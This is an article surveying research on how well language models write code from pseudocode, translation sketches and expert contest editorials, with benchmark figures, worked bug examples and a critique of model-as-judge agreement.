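```cpp
int cnt = 0, now = -1;
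for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    // other steps
    int cnt = 1, now = v[i];
}
```

The line should be `cnt = 1, now = v[i];`, which updates the variables declared above the loop. With `int` in front, it creates two new variables that disappear at the end of each pass, and the original `now` and `cnt` never change. C++ allows an inner block to reuse a name, so the program compiles. Only a test that depends on those values will expose the fault.

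Newer models can take the pseudocode for a whole program as input, including any earlier line that declares N. *A Comparative Study on Code Generation with Transformers* (2024) joined SPoC's lines into whole programs for this reason, and because translating them separately had caused initialisation errors. But in *RLSF*, Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024) found that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 solved only 21.0% when given the pseudocode for whole programs from the unseen problems.

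Jha and colleagues also trained small models on SPoC with a reward for code that compiled. The share of programs from stable-code-instruct-3b that compiled rose from 12.0% to 48.4%, but pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 9.2%. For code-gemma-2b, the share that compiled rose from 11.3% to 54.9% and pass@1 rose from 9.0% to 12.8%. For both models, the share of compiling programs that were correct fell from about four in five to about one in five. When the reward also reflected test results and marked faulty lines, code-gemma-2b's pass@1 reached 28.8%.

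Later work applies similar constraints while the model is writing. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) block any token that would make a type error unavoidable. This cut compilation errors in TypeScript by more than half across six open models, but raised pass@1 on new programs by only a relative 3.5%. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, got worse results with the same approach. The pass rate of Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 72.3%, because the type checker doesn't cover all of TypeScript and rejected some valid code. Mündler and colleagues had avoided this by using the checker only when the model's unconstrained program failed to compile. Without constraints, 98.1% of Qwen's programs compiled, so about 16% compiled but failed the tests.

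Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, revive the idea behind prefix-based pruning. They fill the gaps in an unfinished Rust program with placeholders, compile it while the model is still writing, and give the model any error message. They tested this in July 2026 on translating C libraries into Rust. With Claude Opus 4.8, 51.8% of outputs failed to compile without feedback, 7.5% with feedback after each complete draft, and 2.6% with feedback during writing as well. The share that passed the tests rose from 32.0% without feedback to 61.0% with feedback after each draft, but only to 62.3% when feedback during writing was added. With both kinds of feedback, about 35% of outputs compiled but failed their tests.

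## Coding from given pseudocode in Python, C++ and Rust

SPoC's pseudocode follows each program line by line, which is more detail than most plans contain. In *Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving* (February 2025), Wu, Chen and colleagues gave models shorter pseudocode that describes a whole solution. Their benchmark, PseudoEval, compares how often a model writes a correct program from the problem statement with how often it does so from pseudocode for a working solution. A model that fails only when given the problem statement could code the solution but not find it. If it also fails with the pseudocode, the coding is probably at fault.

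The problems come from the interview-practice site LeetCode and were taken from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new contest problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. For each problem, the researchers took the most upvoted solutions in Python, C++ and Rust and confirmed that LeetCode's judge accepted them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then rewrote each solution as pseudocode. The pseudocode had to be complete enough for a competent programmer to code it without guessing. It also had to be language-agnostic, with no number types, type conversions or features peculiar to one language, and concise, with phrases in place of simple loops and well-known algorithms referred to by name. The C++ solutions shrank from about 18 lines to 13 lines of pseudocode.

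Concise pseudocode can be incomplete. One C++ solution spelled out the sieve of Eratosthenes, a classic method for listing prime numbers, and R1 reduced it to an instruction to use the sieve. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B could code this in all three languages, but small models such as Phi-3.5 did worse, and their success rates fell to zero in Rust. PseudoEval counts their failures as coding failures, though a model may fail because it doesn't know the sieve well enough.

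The coder receives the pseudocode and a function signature, which gives the names and types of the inputs and the output. It doesn't receive the problem statement. This stops it from misreading the problem, but it also hides the limits on the inputs, which programmers normally use to choose number types.

### How much the pseudocode helped

Ten models, all from 2024, wrote ten programs for each of 333 problems in each language. Half of the models have fewer than ten billion parameters, which is small even by the standards of that year. Average pass@1 was as follows:

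| Language | Coding from | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Problem | 63% | 29% | 9% | 38% |
| Python | Pseudocode | 83% | 75% | 58% | 75% |
| C++ | Problem | 60% | 27% | 10% | 35% |
| C++ | Pseudocode | 80% | 64% | 42% | 66% |
| Rust | Problem | 50% | 19% | 5% | 28% |
| Rust | Pseudocode | 65% | 40% | 25% | 46% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding the solution is the main bottleneck, and that coding matters relatively more in C++, and especially in Rust, than in Python. Results on hard problems, which depend most on finding a good algorithm, support the first claim: pseudocode raised Python scores on them from 9% to 58%. In C++, every model also did better with one attempt from pseudocode than with ten attempts from the problem alone.

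Giving the models pseudocode cut the average share of failing Python programs from 62% to 25%, a reduction of about 60%. The reduction was 48% in C++ and only 25% in Rust. On average, then, coding in Rust was a bigger obstacle for these models than finding the solution, which is a stronger conclusion than the researchers drew.

The average hides large differences between models. The share of problems that a model still fails when it has a correct plan is its implementation gap:

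| Model | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 9% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 18% | 37% |
| Phi-4 14B | 15% | 26% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 49% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 49% | 65% | 90% |

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 17% of the hard problems in Rust from the problem statement alone and 60% when given pseudocode, so the pseudocode eliminated a little over half of its failures. Phi-3.5, a weaker model, solved 2% from the problem statement and none from the pseudocode, so knowing the algorithm did not help it.

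Much of the trouble with Rust is that its compiler rejects programs that other languages would run. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) had models write code from problem statements alone. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which is also in PseudoEval, compilation failures accounted for 31% of test results in Rust, 13% in C++ and 1% in Python. They suggest this is because Rust has strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of data, and because the models' training data contains less Rust code.

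### An index that cannot go below zero

One of PseudoEval's problems involves a failure that the Rust compiler doesn't catch. The player in a game has some energy and a list of enemies, each with an energy of its own. With the variables renamed, the pseudocode amounts to this:

```
sort energies, smallest first
points = 0
pos = last index of energies
while pos >= 0 and energies[0] <= energy:
    points += energy // energies[0]
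    energy = energy mod energies[0]
    energy += energies[pos]
    pos -= 1
return points
```

Each pass uses as much energy as possible on the weakest enemy (`//` divides and rounds down), keeps the remainder, and adds the energy of the strongest enemy not yet used. Suppose the enemies have energies 2 and 3 and the player starts with 2. The first pass earns 1 point, leaves 0 energy, adds 3, and moves `pos` from 1 to 0. The second earns 1 more point, leaves 1 energy, adds 2, and moves `pos` to −1. The loop ends and the answer is 2.

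The obvious Rust version of the third line is

`let mut pos = arr.len() - 1;`

In Rust, the length of a list has the type `usize`, an unsigned type that can't hold a negative number. Subtracting 1 leaves the type unchanged, so `pos` is unsigned too. The loop condition `pos >= 0` still compiles, but it is always true. When `pos` is 0 and the last line of the loop subtracts 1, `pos` can't become −1.

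A debug build stops with an error at the subtraction. In an optimised release build, the subtraction normally wraps around to the largest possible value, 2⁶⁴ − 1 on a 64-bit machine, and the loop continues. The other half of the condition doesn't stop it, because the previous pass added `energies[0]` to the player's energy. The third pass therefore awards an extra point and then tries to read the list at position 2⁶⁴ − 1, which crashes the program. The same thing happens on every input except those where the player starts with less energy than any enemy requires.

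Only Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and none of the less powerful models, wrote code that avoids this. Its program converts the length to `isize`, a signed type, before subtracting, and converts `pos` back to `usize` when it reads the list.

The human solution behind the pseudocode also used an unsigned index, but it relied on the wraparound to end its loop. The loop ran while `pos` was no larger than the length of the list, so it stopped when `pos` wrapped around to an enormous value. R1 replaced this condition with `pos >= 0` and, as instructed, left out the types.

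This is an implementation bug much like Bloch's in binary search. The plan is correct, but the number type can't hold one of its values. Python runs this pseudocode almost as written. C++ does too if the programmer declares `pos` as an `int`, but not if `pos` keeps the unsigned type that C++ also uses for lengths. Rust programmers tend to find out about such errors because, as Nogueira and colleagues point out, an integer overflow crashes a Rust debug build, whereas in C, C++ or Java it usually passes a wrong value along.

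### Cumulative sums

On 16 problems, GPT-4o-mini was less successful in Python with the pseudocode than without it. In one of PseudoEval's examples, players in a circle pass a ball k places, then 2k, then 3k, until someone receives it for a second time, and the program must list the players who never had it. The pseudocode multiplies k by each of the "cumulative sums" of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which are 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on, but the generated program multiplied k by the original numbers.

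With five players, k = 2 and the correct multipliers, the ball goes to players 1, 3, 2 and then 3 again, so players 4 and 5 never receive it. The generated program sends it to 1, 3, 5, 2 and 4 before it returns to 1, and reports that every player received it.

Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to ambiguous wording. That seems too lenient, because "cumulative sums" has a standard meaning and Python's `accumulate()` function computes them. This is an implementation bug, but the experiment made it harder to avoid, since a model also given the rules of the game might have inferred that the ball travels further on each turn.

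### Is the pseudocode a fair plan?

R1 wrote the pseudocode from finished programs, so it may contain details that nobody would have decided before coding. For example, R1's line for setting the index in the energy game contains `arr.len()`, which is Rust notation, although the pseudocode was supposed to be language-agnostic.

The researchers tested part of this worry by having models code in one language from pseudocode based on another, and it made little difference. Average pass@1 in Python was 75% or 76% whichever language the pseudocode came from, and in Rust it ranged from 44% to 47%. Pseudocode from Python solutions was the least useful for C++ and Rust, apparently because Python programs often call library functions that those languages lack, and the pseudocode doesn't explain how to implement them. These results are good evidence that leaked notation hardly matters. They don't rule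 out a more general leak, because all the pseudocode came from working programs, in which the order of steps, the loop bounds and the edge cases were already worked out.

The wording of the pseudocode matters more. Experienced programmers also wrote pseudocode for 55 of the C++ solutions. The models averaged 53% with the human pseudocode and 62% with R1's, and GPT-4o-mini went from 60% to 78%. The implementation gap therefore depends on both the model and the style of the plan, and a difference of a few points between two studies may come entirely from the plans.

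R1 also made mistakes, including a plan error on the problem of finding the largest sum among stretches of a list whose first and last numbers differ by k. For the list [-1, -3] and k = 2, the answer is −4. The original Python returns 0 only if no such stretch exists, but R1's last line returns the larger of the sum and 0, so it gives 0 here.

To remove faulty pseudocode, the researchers dropped the 22 tasks that all ten models failed in all ten attempts. This filter could also discard correct pseudocode that is merely hard to code, which would make the models look better than they are. But the dropped tasks are only about 2% of the total, so counting them all as failures would lower the overall average by just a point or two. It is harder to measure how much faulty pseudocode the filter may have missed. A task was kept if even one of its hundred programs passed, so if a strong model happened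 to correct a mistake in the pseudocode, the task stayed in the benchmark and every model that coded the pseudocode as written was marked wrong.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun PseudoEval with models from 2026. The best newer evidence on the Rust gap comes from Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, who in June 2026 reported how 24 open models solved the same LiveCodeBench problems in twelve languages, without pseudocode. These are some of their pass@1 results on problems from February to May 2025:

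| Model | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 27.5% | 26.9% | 24.7% |

An algorithm that is correct and fast enough in Python is also correct and fast enough in Rust, so the large gaps between the two languages must come mainly from coding. GPT-OSS-120B has almost no gap, which shows that Rust needn't be especially hard for a model. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that many reasoning models are trained too heavily on Python.

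Qwen2.5-Coder 32B appears in both studies. Its Python and Rust scores differ by less than three points here, but by 16 points when it was given PseudoEval's pseudocode. A model that can't find the algorithm fails in every language, so the gap between its scores can hide differences in how well it codes in each language when given a plan.

Other recent benchmarks separate planning from coding less cleanly. In August 2026, *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish) tested coding from pseudocode on 300 Python tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the pseudocode, the reference programs and the tests as well as the solutions. On a sample of 100 tasks, Gemini's programs passed 97% of the tests for easy tasks and 71% for hard ones. Human raters still gave the programs for hard tasks 4.69 out of 5 for correctness, so programs that visibly follow their plan evidently look more correct than they are. *ISA-Bench*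 (2026), which covers low-level code, has judges score a model's plan and its program separately, so an off-by-one error lowers only the program's score.

### Translating programs through pseudocode

*Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shares four authors with PseudoEval and studies what happens when pseudocode has to describe everything a program does. The study, from October 2025, used accepted solutions to 323 LeetCode problems in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Five models (Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 7B, Phi-4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite) translated each solution into the other five languages, which makes 9,690 tasks.

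A model either translated the program directly or first described it in pseudocode and then coded from that. In a third version, it could also consult the original program while coding from the pseudocode. Each method had ten attempts, and the score is pass@10. This is more lenient than PseudoEval's pass@1, but reasonable for translation, because a programmer can run the original and the candidates on the same inputs and keep one that agrees. The averages were:

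| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 92.1% | 82.9% | 62.0% |
| Through the model's own pseudocode | 86.3% | 73.9% | 51.9% |
| Through its own pseudocode, with the original program | 92.7% | 83.6% | 63.7% |
| Five attempts by each of the two methods that use the original program | 95.9% | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| Through DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode | 93.4% | 83.9% | 63.4% |

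Pseudocode alone did worse than direct translation, but combining the two did best because they tend to fail on different programs. Pseudocode no longer did worse when R1 wrote it, so much of the loss came from models describing the program badly rather than coding badly. Coding ability still mattered. Given the same R1 pseudocode, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B succeeded on 73.8% of hard tasks and the 7B version on 53.9%.

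Writing pseudocode first can help a model translate code correctly. In one example, a short C++ function finds the smallest number that is at least n and has only ones in binary. It computes the number of binary digits as `log2(n) + 1`, rounded down. When Qwen2.5-Coder 32B translated the function directly into Rust, it rounded `log2(n)` up instead, which gives a wrong result only when n is a power of two. For n = 5, both methods give 3 digits and the answer 7. For n = 8, `log2(n)` is exactly 3, so rounding up gives 3 digits instead of 4, and the program returns 7 instead of 15. All five models made similar errors when translating directly, but four got the step right when they first described it in words as the number of bits needed to represent n.

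Language-neutral pseudocode keeps the model from copying constructions that don't work in the target language. Chen and colleagues examined 100 tasks on which pseudocode succeeded and direct translation failed. In 56% of them, the pseudocode helped by leaving out features specific to the original language.

### What the pseudocode left out

They also examined 100 tasks on which direct translation succeeded and pseudocode failed. Some failures had more than one cause. In 66% of the tasks, the pseudocode was wrong. For example, one program replaced a running total with the next number if that number was larger than the total, and otherwise added the number to the total. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's pseudocode instead took the larger of the old total and the new sum. With a total of 3 and a next number of 5, the program gives 5 and the pseudocode gives 8. Direct translation avoided this kind of error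 because a model can copy an expression into another language without working out what it is for.

In 27% of cases, the pseudocode lacked something that the coder needed. Number types and precision were often missing. For example, a C++ program might store the product of 100,000 and 100,000 in a 64-bit integer. If the pseudocode mentions only the multiplication, a Java coder may use an `int`, which is too small for the result, 10 billion. Brief descriptions also left out custom operations. When pseudocode names a standard algorithm that the original program had modified, the coder writes the standard version without the modification.

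The remaining cause, found in 17% of the tasks, was ambiguous wording. Loop bounds are a common example. For a list of three elements, a Rust loop over `0..nums.len()` visits positions 0, 1 and 2. The pseudocode described this loop as running "from 0 to length of nums", and the Go program written from it also visited position 3, which doesn't exist.

Pseudocode written in words can also make the order of arithmetic operations ambiguous. A Java program computed `a+(k-1)/a-1`, which divides by a and then subtracts 1. The pseudocode read "integer division of (k - 1) by a - 1", and the JavaScript version divided by a − 1. With a = 3 and k = 7, the Java program gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and the JavaScript gives 3 + 3 = 6. Letting the model see the original program while coding helped with missing details but didn't resolve this kind of ambiguity.

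Most of these are plan errors. Missing types are the exception, because a resulting overflow is a bug in the code even if a fuller plan would have prevented it. PseudoEval removes types on purpose and counts the resulting failures against the coder, while the translation study counts them as a limitation of the pseudocode.

Later work on translation has tried to restore such details. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, still found in August 2026 that the main problems were logical errors and static semantic errors, which include mismatched types. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations*, give the model the original program along with a summary, type constraints, notes on library functions and small tests. This raised success rates by a factor of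 up to 2.22 over plain prompting, with the largest gains for small models. In their example, a C++ function accepts an identifier only if the whole text is two capital letters followed by four digits. StarCoder2-15B's Java translation accepted text with the pattern anywhere in it, so "xxAB1234" would pass. When given a note that the C++ function requires a full match, the model translated it correctly.

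## Coding from expert solutions to contest problems

Contest editorials leave much more of the program to the coder than PseudoEval's pseudocode, which came from finished programs. In January 2026, Hadhoud and colleagues used such editorials to measure how often models fail when they already have the right algorithm. They collected 83 problems, each with the complete official tests and an editorial by the problem's setter or a tester. Of these, 34 come from exams in a competitive programming course at the National University of Singapore, and 49 from Asian rounds of the ICPC, a contest for university teams. None of the contests are on large practice sites such as Codeforces, so models are less likely to have seen the problems in training, and the course editorials had never been public.

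Nineteen models, the newest being GPT-5 from August 2025, wrote C++ programs under three conditions. In all three, the model had the problem statement, including the input limits, which PseudoEval withheld. It had nothing else in the first condition, wrote its own editorial before the program in the second, and received the expert's editorial in the third. When there was an editorial, the prompt included an instruction to follow it exactly. Each model had one attempt per problem and condition, and couldn't run its code.

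### How much the editorials helped

Average pass@1 barely changed when models wrote their own editorials, but rose by 14.5 percentage points with the expert's. The thirds in this table reflect how many of the human teams in each contest solved the problem:

| Problems | No editorial | Model's own editorial | Expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 41.3% | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Middle third | 22.2% | 21.6% | 39.1% |
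| Hardest third | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| All | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

The models differed widely:

| Model | No editorial | Model's own editorial | Expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
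| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |

The implementation gap averaged 62.3%, ranging from 16.9% for GPT-5 to 91.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5 failed 14 problems when given the expert's editorial. Of these, 11 were in the hardest third, where it solved 62.1% of the problems.

These gaps are much larger than PseudoEval's. GPT-4o-mini failed 18% of PseudoEval's C++ tasks when it had pseudocode, while GPT-4o, the larger model, failed 86.7% of these contest problems even when it had an expert's editorial. The contest problems are harder than PseudoEval's tasks, and the editorials are less detailed than its pseudocode.

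Hadhoud and colleagues also placed each model on the original contest scoreboards. Even with the expert's editorial, only a few models would have finished ahead of about 80% of the teams. The teams had no editorials, but they could resubmit after a failure. In Zheng and colleagues' *LiveCodeBench Pro*, experts who compared models with human contestants were more positive about the models' coding.

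### Why a model's own editorial can lower its score

The average barely changed, but some models' results changed a lot. With their own editorials, o3 fell from 43 solved problems to 38 and GPT-OSS-120B from 34 to 26, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 24 to 38. GPT-5 solved one more problem, which could easily be chance.

Hadhoud and colleagues' explanation for the lower scores is that a model's own editorial often adds little when it is correct, because the model could have found that algorithm while coding, and can do harm when it is wrong. A model that codes directly can drop an approach when the details don't work out, but a model told to follow a finished editorial exactly is likely to code the flawed approach. This explanation fits their finding that coders did at least as well with a stronger model's editorial as with their own.

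One of GPT-5's editorials has such a flaw. In the problem, a university keeps adding rules that one course must come before another, and the program must reject any rule that would make it impossible to finish all the courses in K semesters. A new rule "C before D" is acceptable if the longest chain of courses ending at C and the longest chain starting at D together contain at most K courses. The editorial tracks the chain ending at C but not the one starting at D.

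Suppose K is 2 and course 3 must already come before course 4. The rule "1 before 3" would create the chain 1, 3, 4, which takes three semesters, so the program should reject it. The longest chain ending at course 1 contains only course 1, so a check that ignores what comes after course 3 counts two courses and accepts the rule. GPT-5's program gave wrong answers, and closer attention to the editorial while coding would not have helped.

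*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, July 2025) had found much the same pattern on 200 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Models gained little from their own editorials and sometimes did worse when the analysis was flawed. Official editorials helped much more, but the models still failed many difficult problems. On hard problems, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B did about equally well with the official editorial, which suggests that their unaided scores differed mainly because one was better at finding the algorithm. On easy problems, neither gained much from the official editorial, so their remaining failures probably had more to do with details of the code.

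### An expert reads 22 editorials

To find out how often the models' own editorials were at fault, Hadhoud and colleagues had an expert read those that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the 11 problems of one course exam. The expert, an informatics olympiad medallist who had competed in the ICPC World Finals, did not know which model had written which editorial.

Of the 22 editorials, 15 described a correct algorithm. Twelve of those led to accepted programs, two to programs that were too slow, and one to a program that crashed. None of the 7 incorrect editorials led to an accepted program. The overall success rate is therefore the share of correct plans multiplied by the share of correct plans that the models coded successfully:

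$$\frac{15}{22} \times \frac{12}{15} = \frac{12}{22}$$

Of the plans, 68% were correct, and the models coded 80% of those successfully. No program passed with a wrong plan, so the overall pass rate was the product of these two figures, 55%. Seven of the ten failures began in the plan and three arose afterwards. GPT-5 wrote 9 correct plans and coded 8 of them successfully, and R1 wrote 6 and coded 4.

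Twenty-two editorials are too few for precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the share of correct plans runs from 47% to 84%, and the one for coding success runs from 55% to 93%. These overlap too much to establish whether planning or coding was the weaker step. Both intervals are also too narrow because they treat the editorials as independent, although the editorials cover only 11 problems from one exam and one person assessed them all. The 80% coding success rate applies only to problems for which the model found a correct algorithm, and those tend to be the easier ones.

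One of the three failures that followed a correct editorial is clearly an implementation bug. R1's editorial used the same method as the expert's, but its program converted numbers to text for every check and exceeded the time limit. The other two programs came from editorials whose algorithms differed from the official ones. The expert judged those algorithms fast enough, but if that judgement is wrong for the second slow program, as it could be, the fault was in the plan.

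Among the incorrect editorials, five had the wrong algorithm and two had a sound idea that was too slow. The expert found only one serious misreading of a problem, in which R1 added a condition that the statement doesn't contain.

A second editorial also arguably solves the wrong problem, although the expert classified its fault as a wrong algorithm. Computing students and arts students sit in a row of seats divided into pairs, and every computing student must end up in a pair with an arts student. A student can only slide into an empty seat next to them, so nobody can pass anybody else. R1's editorial is written as if students could move freely.

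One of the sample inputs is the row `AAA.CCAC`, where the dot is an empty seat. Students can only slide, so the last C has to pair with the A just before it. The other two Cs are next to each other, and only one of them can use the A on their left, so the correct answer is no. If students could move anywhere, they could sit as `AC AC AC A.`, and the answer would be yes. R1 changed the rules of the problem, so this is a misunderstanding error even though the expert rated the misreading as minor.

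### A model as judge

An expert can need several hours to assess editorials this closely, so Hadhoud and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge all the editorials that the 19 models wrote. It received the problem, the expert's editorial and the model's editorial, and decided whether the model's algorithm would be correct and fast enough. It agreed with the human expert on 18 of the 22 editorials the expert had read (81.8%, kappa = 0.611).

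These figures also reveal how they disagreed. The expert accepted 15 editorials and rejected 7. The reported kappa fits only if the judge accepted 13 and rejected 9, which gives a chance agreement of

$$P_e = \frac{15 \times 13 + 7 \times 9}{22^2} \approx 0.533$$

and so a kappa of (0.818 − 0.533)/(1 − 0.533), or 0.611. With four disagreements in total, the judge must have rejected three editorials that the expert accepted and accepted one that the expert rejected. If it was equally strict with the other editorials, its labels overstate plan errors and understate implementation bugs. Three extra rejections are too few to be sure of that.

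The judge was less reliable at rating how serious an error was, matching the expert on three of the seven incorrect editorials. It did worst at spotting misread problems. It agreed with the expert 90.9% of the time on whether an editorial stated a crucial detail wrongly, but kappa was −0.048, slightly worse than chance. The expert flagged only one editorial for this, so these figures mean that the judge missed it and flagged another, and that all the agreement came from editorials the expert had not flagged. Hadhoud and colleagues report that misreadings were fairly rare among all 19 models, but that result depends on the same judge's ability to spot them.

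The judge's verdicts on algorithms are more useful. For every model, programs were more likely to pass when the judge had accepted the editorial, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.79. A wrong algorithm was the most common fault in most models' editorials, while the Claude models wrote relatively many editorials that had the right idea but an algorithm that was too slow. Most programs written from accepted editorials passed. A few written from editorials that the judge considered wrong also passed, either because the judge was mistaken or because the coder repaired the plan.

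Zhang and colleagues also used a model, o3-mini, as a judge and compared its scores for editorials with the pass rates of programs. The editorials typically scored up to 20 percentage points higher, with the widest gap on problems of medium difficulty. This comparison estimates how much is lost in coding without supplying a plan, but it depends on the judge, because a lenient one would widen the gap even if the programs stayed the same.

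### Are the remaining failures implementation bugs?

A model given an expert's editorial may fail because it can't follow the explanation or fill in a step that the editorial leaves out. The experts wrote for trained contestants, who can fill in such steps. Hadhoud and colleagues therefore go too far in attributing every failure under an editorial to implementation.

For example, in one of their problems, penguins arrive at a line of icebergs, one a day. Each penguin heads for a particular iceberg and, if it is occupied, moves along to the next free one. The program must work out which icebergs are occupied after any given range of days. In the editorial, the expert divides the days into two halves, finds the occupied stretches for each half, and combines them with "a merge sort like operation", but doesn't give the rule for combining them.

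Suppose the penguins from the first half occupy icebergs 1 to 3, and those from the second half, taken alone, would occupy 2 and 3. There are five penguins, so the last two have to move along to icebergs 4 and 5, and the correct result is 1 to 5. The usual way to merge overlapping intervals would give 1 to 3. A coder could derive the correct rule from the problem statement, but nothing in the editorial contradicts the usual merge, so a program that used it would fail partly because the plan was incomplete.

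GPT-5's own editorial for this problem leaves less to work out. It goes through the icebergs in order, and at each one it adds the penguins heading there to those still waiting and lets one stay. On the same example, this fills icebergs 1 to 5. The expert found this editorial easier to follow than the official explanation, and GPT-5's program passed. All 19 models tended to write longer editorials than the experts did.

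DeepSeek-R1's results are the best numerical evidence that the wording of the plan matters. On the 26 easiest problems, R1 solved 23 with its own editorials but only 17 with the experts', so it solved at least six with its own editorial that it failed with the expert's correct one. R1 may have chosen algorithms that were easier to code, and some of the difference may be luck, since it had only one attempt under each condition. But its failures with the expert editorials don't show that these problems were beyond its coding ability.

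In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues gave a model ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The model succeeded in 6.5% of attempts without help, 41.2% with a plan, and 88.8% with the plan and tested helper functions. The functions therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the failures that remained with the plan alone, which suggests that most of the difficulty was in coding individual steps, not in combining them. But the functions both prevent coding mistakes and supply details that the plan omits, so the experiment can't separate implementation bugs from incomplete plans. Ten problems is also a very small sample.

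Hosain and Morol (2025), in *Can Multi-turn Self-refined Single Agent LMs with Retrieval Solve Hard Coding Problems?*, report that OpenAI's o1 solved 17 of 18 previously unsolved contest problems when given a few specific instructions. The instructions may have supplied a missing idea or pointed out a bug, so this result too is compatible with either explanation.

Some failures had nothing to do with following a plan. In the study by Hadhoud and colleagues, 91 of the 4,731 runs produced no C++ code because the models declined to solve the problem, stopped after an explanation or wrote Python instead. These runs make up less than 3% of all failures, but most came from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the measured implementation gaps for those two models are probably somewhat too large.

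The gap is best treated as an upper limit on implementation bugs, because nobody has compared the failed programs with the expert editorials to count how many contradict them. Still, these models often fail to solve a problem even when given a correct idea, and weak general ability can't explain all 14 of GPT-5's failures.

### More attempts and newer models

Allowing only one attempt makes the test stricter than ordinary programming, where programmers often write bugs in a first draft and soon fix them. In a smaller trial, Hadhoud and colleagues let four open models revise, up to five times, programs they had written from their own editorials. The models saw only the verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", not the test inputs. Revising the code helped more than revising the editorial. Doing both helped the two GPT-OSS models further but added little for the Qwen models.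 Many first failures were evidently repairable, but some may not have been implementation bugs, because a model that rewrites its program can also change the algorithm.

Models generally scored lower in Python than in C++, the opposite of PseudoEval's result. Contest time limits are tight, so a correct algorithm that is fast enough in C++ can take too long in Python. A coder that must use Python may therefore be unable to implement the official algorithm within the time limit.

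A 2026 master's thesis by Hadhoud, the first author of the original study, suggests that the gap depends partly on how a model uses the editorial. Hadhoud split the task of turning editorials into code among planning, critique, coding and debugging agents, and used an automated search to improve their prompts. The pass@1 of a model with 20 billion parameters rose from 47.0% to 59.0%, which on 83 problems means ten more solved. The first figure matches GPT-OSS-20B's score with expert editorials in the original study. The thesis used the same 19 models for its main comparison.

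No one seems to have rerun the three conditions with later models. Newer contest results come from models working without expert editorials, so they reflect both planning and coding. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, a September 2026 paper, reports that Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC's score on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics rose from 304 to 502 after five rounds of refinement, but this gain doesn't show how many of the repairs were to the code and how many to the algorithm.

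A rerun would be practical because Hadhoud and colleagues have released the problems and editorials, but programs for the course problems have to be submitted to the judging site Kattis, which keeps their tests private. The rerun would mostly measure performance on the hardest third of the problems, since GPT-5 had already solved all but 3 of the other 54 when given an expert's editorial.

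## Why failed contest submissions failed: LiveCodeBench Pro

The most favourable evidence about models' coding comes from experts who read failed programs line by line. In June 2025, Zheng and colleagues, who included medallists from international programming olympiads, compared 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more algorithm logic errors than the people did, and 25 fewer implementation logic errors. The researchers concluded that the model is strong at implementation.

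The problems come from LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that then held 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and similar contests. The researchers collect each problem during its contest, before any solutions appear online. A model receives the problem statement and writes a C++ program without being able to run it.

"Similar rating" refers to the scale that Codeforces uses for both contestants and problems. A contestant rated r solves a problem rated d with probability

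$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-r)/400}}$$

This gives an even chance when the two ratings are equal and a 1 in 11 chance when the problem is rated 400 points higher. Zheng and colleagues treated each model as a contestant and estimated the rating that best fitted its results. o3-mini's rating was 1777, which put it in the top 5% of human contestants.

### Idea errors and implementation errors

For each failed submission, the experts recorded the judging site's verdict, such as "wrong answer", and whether the program failed the sample inputs in the problem statement. They also labelled the root cause as an error in the idea or in the implementation, with narrower labels under each. Idea errors include faulty algorithm logic and wrong observations (false beliefs about the problem's properties).

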